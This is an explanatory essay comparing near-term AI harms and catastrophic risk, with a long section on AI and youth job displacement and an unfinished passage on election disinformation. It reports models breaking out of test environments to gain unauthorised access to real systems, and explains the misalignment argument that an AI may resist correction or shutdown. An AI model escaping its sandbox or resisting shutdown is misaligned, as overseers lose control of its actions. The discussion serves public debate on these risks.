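# Jobs, Disinformation and Children or Human Extinction: Which AI Risks Should Guide Politicians?

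## Two ways of describing the risks of AI

Governments cannot address every danger from artificial intelligence (AI) at once. Since about 2023, researchers, campaigners and companies have argued publicly over which dangers should come first. Some want AI policy to focus on current and near-term harms, above all lost jobs, election disinformation and damage to children. Others want politicians to give priority to preventing a catastrophe, by which they most often mean human extinction.

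Each side offers a framing, a choice of what to present as the main problem. This choice matters in politics because a description of a problem usually implies who is to blame and what should be done.

In the near-term framing, the problem is the AI that companies sell and institutions use today. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), the journalist Branko Marcetic argues that AI is dangerous because it makes mistakes and people push it into every part of life anyway. His main example comes from a September 2026 CNN report. An analyst in a US special operations command had used a chatbot to prepare a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot invented a shipment of parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and planes had already taken off before officials looked into the report and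 called off the operation. In his account, the fault lies with analysts who trusted the tool too much and a Pentagon in a hurry to adopt it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) makes the more general point that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it. In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, Hanna and Bender want research, including social science, to keep policy focused on preventing the use of AI to hurt people. A politician who agrees will regulate the use of AI, with rules on what an employer, an army or a chatbot company may do with it and who pays when it injures someone.

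The catastrophic-risk framing focuses on AI that does not exist yet, or that exists only inside a few companies, and attributes the danger to a race. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts rated AI risks, calls this "competitive dynamics", in which developers and states hurry to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. On this view, rules on how AI is used do little about the race, so policy has to cover development itself. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports one such proposal, from the US senator Bernie Sanders, to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human thinking.

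### The basic terms, and two routes to extinction

A near-term harm is damage that AI is already doing to people, or that observers expect it to do within a few years, through observable causes. A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills very many people or ruins their lives. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

Writers on both sides treat these as the same. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who warns of extinction, appears to use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. Aidan Gomez, who criticises the focus on extinction, does much the same with "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" only for extinction,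 because the public debate is mostly about extinction.

The proposal leaves out outcomes that some people who worry about AI fear nearly as much as extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes two of them. In an irreversible collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the ability to restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses any real influence over its own future, perhaps while living in comfort. The same paper warns that evidence that AI can cause severe disruption is not yet evidence that it can cause extinction. Aircraft crash and trading algorithms disrupt markets, but nobody concludes from this that aviation or finance will cause human extinction.

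People who take the possibility of human extinction from AI seriously usually name two routes. One is misuse, in which people use AI to do deliberate harm that they lack the skill to do alone. This route doesn't require an AI with goals of its own. Biological weapons are the standard example. Releasing an engineered disease used to require rare expertise, but a language model can now provide some of it, and genes made to order are getting cheaper. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration by Urbina and colleagues, who showed how easily someone could repurpose an AI system built to find medicines. The system generated thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known agent. A list of candidate molecules is still far from being a weapon, and a weapon is far from being enough to cause extinction.

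The other route is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. The argument is that nobody knows how to state exactly what people want, so a powerful system may pursue something slightly different. King Midas made this kind of mistake when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Whatever its goal, the system will pursue it better if it keeps running and gains resources, which gives it a reason to resist being corrected or switched off. If AI also becomes good at improving AI, its abilities may quickly exceed human understanding. People would then be trying to regain control of something that plans and persuades better than they do. Critics dispute each of these steps. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) nonetheless concentrates on loss of control because it could be severe enough to cause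 extinction, and acknowledges that opinions on its probability vary.

### From the 2023 statement to the Coxon resignation

The dispute reached a wide public in the spring of 2023. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence of 22 words. It called for preventing extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no policies. More than a hundred professors of AI signed it, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most-cited computer scientists. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, added that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were also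 urgent, and that societies can manage several risks at once.

Many people did not believe that last part. The reply by Lazar and colleagues is dated the same day as the statement. In June the scientific journal Nature responded to the warnings with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which brings tech firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objected that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The editorial called on governments to invite people who study AI's present harms, and people from the communities most at risk of them, to consultations such as the summit Britain was then preparing.

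The editorial is probably the best-known version of the distraction argument, the claim that talk of extinction takes attention, money or laws away from near-term harms. Neither of its two objections addresses whether extinction is likely. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) criticized the journal for this, complaining that it had dismissed the concern without engaging with it. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) described the critics, now including Nature, as wanting to push the question aside or into the distant future.

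Warnings from inside the industry continued, and most of them faded quickly. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the main ones. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. Two senior OpenAI figures, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned a year later. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic also announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

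On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about three years in AI research, most of it at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports the specific charge against Anthropic, that it races to get there first because it believes it is the only responsible developer. Coxon's resignation post passed 150 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's.

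Colleagues publicly backed Coxon. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of everyone dying within a decade above 10%, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the same week, also supported Coxon, writing that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without better alignment.

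Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it is easy to fall into a "doom loop" of predictions that AI will put 40% of Americans out of work and destroy humanity. Michael, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, thought the free market could reduce the potential harms, together with cooperation across the industry and with government. His answer fits neither framing because he dismissed mass unemployment and extinction in the same sentence. Plenty of politicians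 who want faster adoption of AI would do the same.

Critics on the near-term side objected for other reasons. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, given how many of their predictions have failed. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the tech world was too busy imagining doomsdays to notice the real one that had nearly begun over the Chinese ship. The most careful of these responses is probably Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think and defends him against personal attacks, but rejects the step from there to extinction. He has never seen anyone in that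 world explain convincingly how a clever, hostile machine would get from wanting power to killing every human.

The episode seems to establish that some of the people who know these systems best are sincerely afraid, but not that they are right. VandeHei and Allen think members of Congress should take the warnings seriously, even though they call them impossible to validate. The size of the audience is not evidence that the warnings are true. Lichtenberg points to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's timing also helped the warnings spread, since the American public had already turned against the industry's data centres.

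The post also said little about remedies. Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon never told people what they were supposed to do, which is a little unfair. He asked for more coordination across the industry and, according to *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (Kanchwala, 2026), argued that decisions about safety should not stay inside companies. But these proposals are not specific enough for a legislator to draft a bill.

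### Five questions behind two labels

"Near-term" describes when a risk arises and "catastrophic" describes how large it is, so the two are not opposites, though they may sound like it. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers who divided their field into "near-term" and "long-term" work were mixing four things: how advanced an AI system they had in mind, how far off its effects were, how certain those effects were, and how extreme. A summary of their paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) shows how easily this happens. It defines near-term issues by the evidence for them, as fairly well understood issues with concrete examples. It defines long-term issues as those that might arise far in the future from much more advanced AI, but also includes lasting effects on race relations and international security.

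A politician deciding what to do about a harm needs to know how soon it could come, how good the evidence for it is, how badly it hurts each person it reaches, how many people it reaches, and whether anyone can undo it. To rate how badly a harm hurts each person, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) borrows a scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on which a harm can be imperceptible, endurable (serious, but life remains worth living) or crushing (death, or a permanent and drastic loss in the quality of life). Four cases, two about work and two about safety, show how little these five factors depend on one another.

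| Case | How soon? | How well evidenced? | How severe for each person? | How widespread? | How reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm stops hiring juniors | This year | The freeze is plain to see; AI's part in it is harder to prove | Endurable for most | The applicants to one firm | Largely: the firm can hire again |
| Unemployment jumps to 20% | Disputed | A forecast | Endurable for many, crushing for some | A whole country or more | Partly, over years |
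| A teenager dies after months with a chatbot | Now | Conversations leave a record; the cause of death may stay in dispute | Crushing | One person and a family | Not at all |
| An AI-run attack on a power grid | Perhaps within a few years | An extrapolation from smaller break-ins | Endurable for most, fatal for some | Up to millions | The power returns; the dead do not |

Only the hiring freeze clearly fits the near-term label. It is happening now, anyone can check it, and a change of policy could reverse most of it. The teenager's death is just as near in time, but for the teenager it is as bad and as final as extinction would be. It falls outside the catastrophic category because it has too few victims. Someone who thinks a company owes a particular duty to an individual child will not put the death far down the list of harms, as someone who ranks them by number of victims would.

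The jump to 20% unemployment is a stranger case. Critics of doomsday talk routinely list job losses among the real, present harms. A hiring freeze is one of these, but 20% unemployment is a prediction about how AI systems and employers will behave. *The AI Risk Spectrum* groups mass unemployment with dangers that could disrupt whole economies and cause political upheaval. The evidence for it is more like the evidence for the extinction scenarios than the evidence for the hiring freeze, so Michael was at least consistent in dismissing it along with extinction.

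The attack on the grid fits both descriptions. It suits the near-term framing because it needs no superintelligence, could come soon, and ordinary computer security would help to prevent it. It is also a clear example of misuse or of a system out of control. The evidence for this risk has been changing too. Before the summer of 2026, a model breaking into outside systems during a test was mostly hypothetical, but then two companies reported it. Those incidents were nowhere near a blackout, but they show that a risk can move from one category to another while politicians are still debating the categories.

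The ship incident also fits both descriptions of AI risk. Marcetic uses it to argue against a fixation on superintelligence, but he points out that a war between the United States and China could go nuclear and threaten the survival of the species. A present-day chatbot that tends to produce false information could then cause the extinction that the other camp fears.

Experts' ratings of individual risks don't follow the division between the two camps either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm at 16.6% for competitive dynamics, the race that worries the catastrophe camp, and at 12.8% for false or misleading information that AI systems spread inadvertently, a standard item on lists of present harms. The confidence intervals, roughly 12% to 22% and 9% to 18%, mostly overlap. The experts evidently saw false information as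 more than a small, near-term problem, although their ratings are opinions rather than measurements and concern catastrophe, which is a lower bar than extinction.

The labels do more damage because they are used outside academia. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, note that the boundaries of a field affect who is treated as an expert and whom governments consult, which was half of Nature's complaint. They propose counting all work that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety, whether it deals with biased software or bioterrorism, and judging each effort on its merits. This removes an arbitrary distinction but leaves open how a minister with one bill and one budget should rank those efforts.

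Time is the least useful of the five questions for telling the camps apart. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years. Someone who expects extinction by 2030 considers it a near-term risk, and a more urgent one than most of the risks usually given that label. Most sceptics object mainly because they think the danger is unreal or that nobody can know, rather than because it is far off. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments into chains of reasoning, traces the disagreement over precaution to different standards of evidence and different priorities among risks. Two of the sceptical speakers it covers argued that a distant danger can wait, while five argued that other catastrophic threats, such as climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, are more credible or nearly certain.

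For this reason some people prefer to call the two kinds of risk "grounded" and "speculative". A grounded risk is one that people can observe, count and trace to a cause. A speculative risk rests on argument and extrapolation from past events. The camps disagree about how far a government should act on an argument when it cannot yet point to a case, and these labels reflect that disagreement. A drawback is that "speculative" sounds like an insult. It should not be read as "unlikely", since a nuclear chain reaction was also speculative until someone produced one.

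The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* uses the Collingridge dilemma to describe the problem with waiting until a risk becomes grounded. Early on, nobody can predict what a technology will do, and by the time its effects are clear, it is often too late to change them. The paper suggests studying effects 5 to 15 years ahead, which are close enough to infer from current research and far enough off that they can still be changed. The dilemma is most serious for irreversible harms, above all extinction. It also applies to work, where the hiring freeze is already grounded and the 20% is not.

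## Job displacement

"AI is taking jobs" can refer to the hiring freeze, to the 20% unemployment rate, or to several milder things. Strictly, job displacement is the loss of work because a machine takes over tasks that people used to do for pay. It need not raise unemployment. Statisticians count people as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one, so a translator who loses every client may never enter the figures if she is driving a delivery van a week later or gives up and retires early. In the euro area, the unemployment rate of 25- to 29-year-olds went from 8.9% in early 2023 to 9.0% in early 2026 (European Central Bank, 2026). That rules out a surge in unemployment in this age group, but some of them may have ended up in worse jobs than they trained for.

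AI can also hurt workers without anyone losing a job. When a firm stops hiring juniors, it harms people who never worked there and cannot prove that they would have. A firm may keep all its staff but pay them less, because AI lets less experienced people do the same work, or keep staff and pay the same but change what people do. Layoffs appear in records of people leaving, hiring freezes in records of people joining, and changed tasks usually only when someone asks the workers. Economists who seem to contradict each other about AI and jobs have often just measured different things.

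### The task model and a worked example

Most of these economists use Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model, which treats production as a list of tasks. For each task, the employer uses whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. Automation happens when a machine becomes cheaper for a task that a person used to do. Workers then lose that task and each unit of output needs less labour, which is called the displacement effect.

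Automation lowers costs. If prices also fall, customers buy more, and employers need more people for the tasks that aren't automated. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. Over time, employers also create tasks in which people have an advantage, such as checking the machine's output, and this reinstatement effect brings back some labour.

Total wages equal total output multiplied by labour's share of it. Automation raises output but lowers labour's share, while new tasks raise that share again. If automation lifts output by 10% and cuts labour's share from 60% to 54%, wages fall from 60 to 59.4 for every 100 of the original output, so workers as a group lose slightly even though the economy has grown. The worst technology for workers is therefore one that is barely cheaper than the person it replaces, because workers lose the task and almost no saving is left to create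 demand elsewhere.

The increase in demand depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If AI doubles each worker's output and the price halves, the quantity sold is multiplied by 2^e, assuming *e* is constant. Each unit takes half the labour, so employment is multiplied by 2^e ÷ 2, or 2^(e−1).

If AI doubles the output of each translator in an industry of 100 and the price of translation halves, the number of jobs depends on *e*, the price elasticity of demand. If *e* is 0.5, because clients need only a limited amount of translation, about 71 translators remain. If *e* is 1.5, because firms start translating things they never translated before, the industry employs about 141. If *e* is 1, employment stays at 100. The technology is the same in all three cases, so knowing what AI can do is not enough to predict the number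 of jobs.

The example assumes that firms pass on the whole saving, but they may not. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 French firms surveyed by the Banque de France in early 2026 expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years and did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If the price of translation drops by only a quarter, even the favourable elasticity of 1.5 leaves 77 translators out of 100. If the price doesn't drop at all, 50 remain whatever the elasticity. The firms would then keep the savings as profit and spend or invest them, though perhaps not on work that translators can do.

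The formula also leaves out the cost of running the AI, changes in wages, and the possibility that demand becomes less elastic once clients have all the translation they want. It doesn't distinguish between workers, so the 141 could all be senior people. Above all, it assumes that every unit of output still needs some human labour. If AI can do the whole job, extra demand for translation creates no work for translators, and people who forecast mass unemployment expect something close to that.

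The example also omits new tasks, and there is some evidence that AI creates them. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations. Where employers actively promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, such as reviewing AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% where employers did not. Nobody knows whether that is enough to replace the lost tasks. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes AI as both substituting for labour and stimulating demand for it, and calls the overall effect still uncertain.

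### The evidence up to autumn 2026

The most discussed evidence comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks, and compares workers of the same age across the groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, when the data end, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of people their age in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

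Part of the 19% gap reflects growth elsewhere, so it doesn't mean that jobs fell by 19%. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%, so the same paper finds no evidence of displacement across the economy. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they pushed them out. Rates of leaving fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly adjusted.

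Another result makes AI a more plausible cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on requests to its Claude models to separate occupations in which users mostly hand tasks over to the AI from those in which they mostly work alongside it. Youth employment fell in the first group and was flat or rising in the second. Their tentative explanation is that language models are good at the written knowledge people acquire in formal education, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and less good at what people learn on the job.

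French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, tracked permanent contracts from January 2019 to March 2026. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the study covered more than 1,500 occupations and found that permanent hiring of 21- to 29-year-olds had fallen since November 2022 by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. The difference is smaller for older workers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop in exposed occupations at about 75,000 hires a year.

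But fewer young people left jobs in those occupations, too. Endings of permanent contracts fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. When fewer people leave, a firm can hire much less without shrinking. This would fit the study's finding that total employment at firms reporting intensive use of AI did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Graduates looking for work are still not much better off if a firm stays the same size but has no vacancies than if it shrinks.

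Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people to get their* (2026) describes falling youth employment in AI-exposed fields in Sweden alongside rising employment of older workers, though the researchers link the overall drop in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, mentions similar findings for hiring in the United States and Britain.

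Data from other countries show less evidence of displacement. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records of pay and hours through December 2024 and compared chatbot users with similar people who did not use them. They found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Part of the reason is that users saved only about 3% of their time on average, according to an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models*. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports on a study in Norway, where 35% of workers used generative AI in 2025, the highest share in Europe. The researchers tried three methods and found no evidence that young workers were especially vulnerable.

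A Statistics Canada study found little evidence in November 2026 that AI was behind the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Earlier that year, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment was generally growing regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* notes that growth was weaker for people under 30 and for people without a degree. AI does not easily explain the weaker growth among people without a degree, since exposed jobs are more likely to require one.

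Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found that Canada's labour market weakness was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Few teenagers work as programmers or analysts. More than 89% of the rise in youth unemployment came from weak hiring rather than from people losing jobs, so a hiring freeze can evidently raise youth unemployment sharply even if AI contributes little. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed workers in occupations exposed to AI have had growing difficulty finding a job compared with those in less exposed ones. But it dates the rise in their unemployment risk from 2019, well before ChatGPT.

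Reports from the autumn of 2026 are also mixed. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) covers one that found AI was not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment. *L'IA était censée frapper de plein fouet les jeunes diplômés*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, describes research that found no significant, general replacement of young graduates. Most of the research's comparisons between groups from 2022 to 2026 were not statistically significant, but that does not show there was no effect.

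### Why the results differ

Findings on job displacement depend heavily on what researchers count as contact with AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* describes the common method of combining a measure of AI exposure or use with employment data by occupation. Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular employer has adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard use Danish data to test the AI explanation more directly. They find the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations, but firms that adopted chatbots did not drive it, which weakens the case that AI was the cause.

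An American study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025), summarised by AI World, found the opposite. They used data on 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. At firms that adopted AI, junior hiring slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023 while senior employment kept growing. They identified adopters by advertisements for staff to integrate AI, and firms that advertise for such staff are probably unusual in other ways. The slowdown also began suspiciously early, when ChatGPT was a few months old and few companies could have reorganised their work around it.

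Anticipation may explain some of this. An employer who expects AI to do a junior employee's work in two years has a reason not to hire one now, even if the firm doesn't use AI yet. A speaker at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, argued that firms naturally start by limiting recruitment when a technology is immature. If both adopters and non-adopters have cut back for this reason, comparing them will miss part of the effect. However, anticipation is hard to test, and it would be too convenient to assume that every study finding no effect has missed one.

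Interest rates are the usual rival explanation. They rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT spread, and hurt technology firms that depended on cheap borrowing. Those firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been correcting for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer both points reasonably well. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates peaked, and it persists when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. As for overhiring, exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations by November 2022, and then fell below it.

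A more recent possible explanation for youth unemployment is remote work. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research which found that working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people. Remote jobs and AI-exposed jobs overlap heavily, since both are done at a computer. In the American payroll data, though, remote work explains only a little of the fall in youth employment in AI-exposed occupations. Youth employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth, or about 15 after controlling for remote work.

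Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the result much more, halving the gap to about 9 points. Also controlling for interest rates and remote work brings it to 8, with a margin of error that includes zero. This could mean that something else is wrong with the job market for graduates, or that the education control removes part of the real effect, because AI affects graduates by doing what they learned at university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave both possibilities open and call their results descriptive rather than causal. They also acknowledge that the gap is larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys.

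AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed occupations in the United States and France, but nobody has established by how much. The Danish result is weaker evidence now than when it was published, because its data end in December 2024 and AI systems have since become far more capable. So far, there is no good evidence that AI has displaced workers of all ages on a large scale.

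### Forecasts of mass white-collar job loss

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022. As a rough estimate, if half of those jobs disappeared, fewer than 3% of all workers would lose their jobs. The true figure would be somewhat higher because some entry-level workers are over 25. But for unemployment to reach 10–20%, AI would also have to displace a great many experienced workers, and the same data show no gap for them.

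Institut Jacques Delors (2026), a French think tank, attributes the few changes in employment so far mainly to other causes. But it warns of a possible "tsunami" in office jobs from 2028, as AI agents that can carry out whole assignments become more common. It counts more than 300 million jobs worldwide as vulnerable to automation and expects 150 to 200 million new ones. Even if every vulnerable job disappeared, the net loss would be 100 to 150 million, or around 3% to 4% of the roughly 3.5 billion people who work. Losses on that scale would be comparable to those in a serious recession and concentrated in rich countries, but most jobs would remain. The count of vulnerable jobs is also an estimate of what machines could do, not a forecast of job losses. The same is true of an older Goldman Sachs estimate, cited at the French parliamentary hearing, that AI could automate 17% to 30% of human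 work.

Acemoglu is the best-known doubter. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he multiplies the estimated share of the economy's tasks that firms will profitably hand to AI within ten years (about 4.6%) by the estimated average cost saving on those tasks (about 14%). This gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Fortune (2026) describes him as sparring in public with Erik Brynjolfsson, the lead author of the payroll study, who expects far larger gains.

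The task model's account of mediocre technology implies that a small productivity gain isn't necessarily good for workers. But if AI affects under 5% of tasks, displacement on the scale Amodei describes could hardly happen. The weak point is the 4.6% figure, which Acemoglu got by multiplying an estimate of the share of tasks exposed to AI, about 20%, by the share of computer-vision tasks that another study found profitable to automate, about 23%. Both figures describe older technology, and the result now looks too low for systems that can complete an assignment on their own. Firms may be slow to adopt those systems, though. According to the same French hearing, only a third of American companies had even run an exploratory project with AI agents.

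Amodei's forecast would require a sharp break from the current trend. Fortune reported that the American youth gap was growing by about half a percentage point a month. On the measure Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer, it grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, which is closer to a third of a point a month. At that pace, it would take about two and a half more years to reach 30%. A sharp break is possible if AI goes from assisting with tasks to doing whole jobs, but the employment figures don't show one yet.

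### Remedies and their record

Most of the remedies politicians discuss help people who lose a job, but the evidence so far is mainly about people who never get one. This mismatch weakens several of the proposals.

Retraining is the most popular response to job displacement, and DG Trésor wants public authorities to support workers who have to change occupation. On average, retraining has a mediocre record. Card, Kluve and Weber (2018), in *What Works?*, pooled more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes and found effects near zero in the short run that became more positive after two or three years. Programmes that train people for a specific local industry and screen applicants first have done considerably better in randomised trials. France ran a large skills plan from 2018 to 2023, meant to train two million young and long-term unemployed people with few qualifications. According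 to the country's public auditors, whose verdict appears in a Gendarmerie nationale dossier, the government immediately abandoned the plan's larger aim of reforming the training system, having never set a budget framework across ministries or defined precise goals.

AI also makes it uncertain which occupations will still need people when a retraining course ends. Some people may learn more from using AI tools at work than from a course. In Denmark, the earnings of chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. However, these users chose to move and were probably more ambitious to begin with.

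Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they take a new job at lower pay, so that they don't hold out for a job like the old one. An American scheme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade covered up to half the gap for two years, but only for those aged 50 or over. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares people just above that age with people just below it. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the scheme paid for itself. Such good evidence is unusual for a labour policy. However, wage insurance doesn't help a 23-year-old who has no previous wage to insure, and it depends on there being other jobs to take.

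Layoff reporting would require employers to state when AI is the reason for a dismissal. Governments would learn of these job losses sooner, though reporting creates no jobs. Employers have reasons to misreport in both directions, since blaming AI can make ordinary cost-cutting look modern and admitting to it can bring bad publicity. New York State added a question about automation to its mandatory layoff notices in 2025, and in the early months hardly any employer ticked the box. Layoff notices also don't show hiring freezes. Timely public data on hiring by age and occupation would be more useful, and the French and American studies show that such data can be built from records that tax offices, social insurers and payroll firms already hold.

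A tax on automation is meant to slow displacement and raise money for those it hurts. The better argument for it is that the US tax code already favours machines over workers. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxes labour at 25% or more and equipment and software at around 5%, which can make a machine worth buying even when it is no better than the worker. Narrowing that gap would discourage mediocre automation in particular. A special tax on AI is harder to design, because officials would have to define AI and decide, for example, whether a spreadsheet that writes its own formulas counts. No large economy has tried a broad tax of this kind, so its effects are unknown.

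Income support is the only one of these measures that still works if there are too few jobs. Vivalt and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. The first group worked about 1.3 hours a week less, and the share who had or were looking for a job was 2 percentage points lower. Critics object to this reduction in work, but it would matter much less in an economy with too few jobs. The trial could not test how a government would fund such a scheme for everyone while revenue from taxes on wages, the largest source in many countries, was falling.

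## Disinformation and elections

The evidence on AI and elections is more indirect than the evidence on jobs, because payroll records show whom a firm hired but no record shows why someone voted as they did. It also often combines things that call for different responses.

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive people. Misinformation is false content whatever the intent, so a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong polling date by mistake produces misinformation but not disinformation. Satire is also false, but its makers expect the audience to notice. Legitimate persuasion is an open attempt to change someone's mind with claims the speaker has good reason to believe. Elections could not work without it, and it probably changes more votes than fake content does.

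Real cases often mix these categories. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe one from the 2024 US presidential campaign in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Donald Trump shared AI-generated images of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts and a fabricated picture of the singer Taylor Swift endorsing him. One batch of the images carried a satire label, and two of the pictures were real photographs of a supporter, so knowing which images were AI-generated isn't enough to tell which ones misled voters.

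### From a fake to a changed result

A false item can change an election result only if someone makes it and gets it onto a platform or into the news, voters see it, some of them believe it, and some of those believers vote differently or stay at home because of it.

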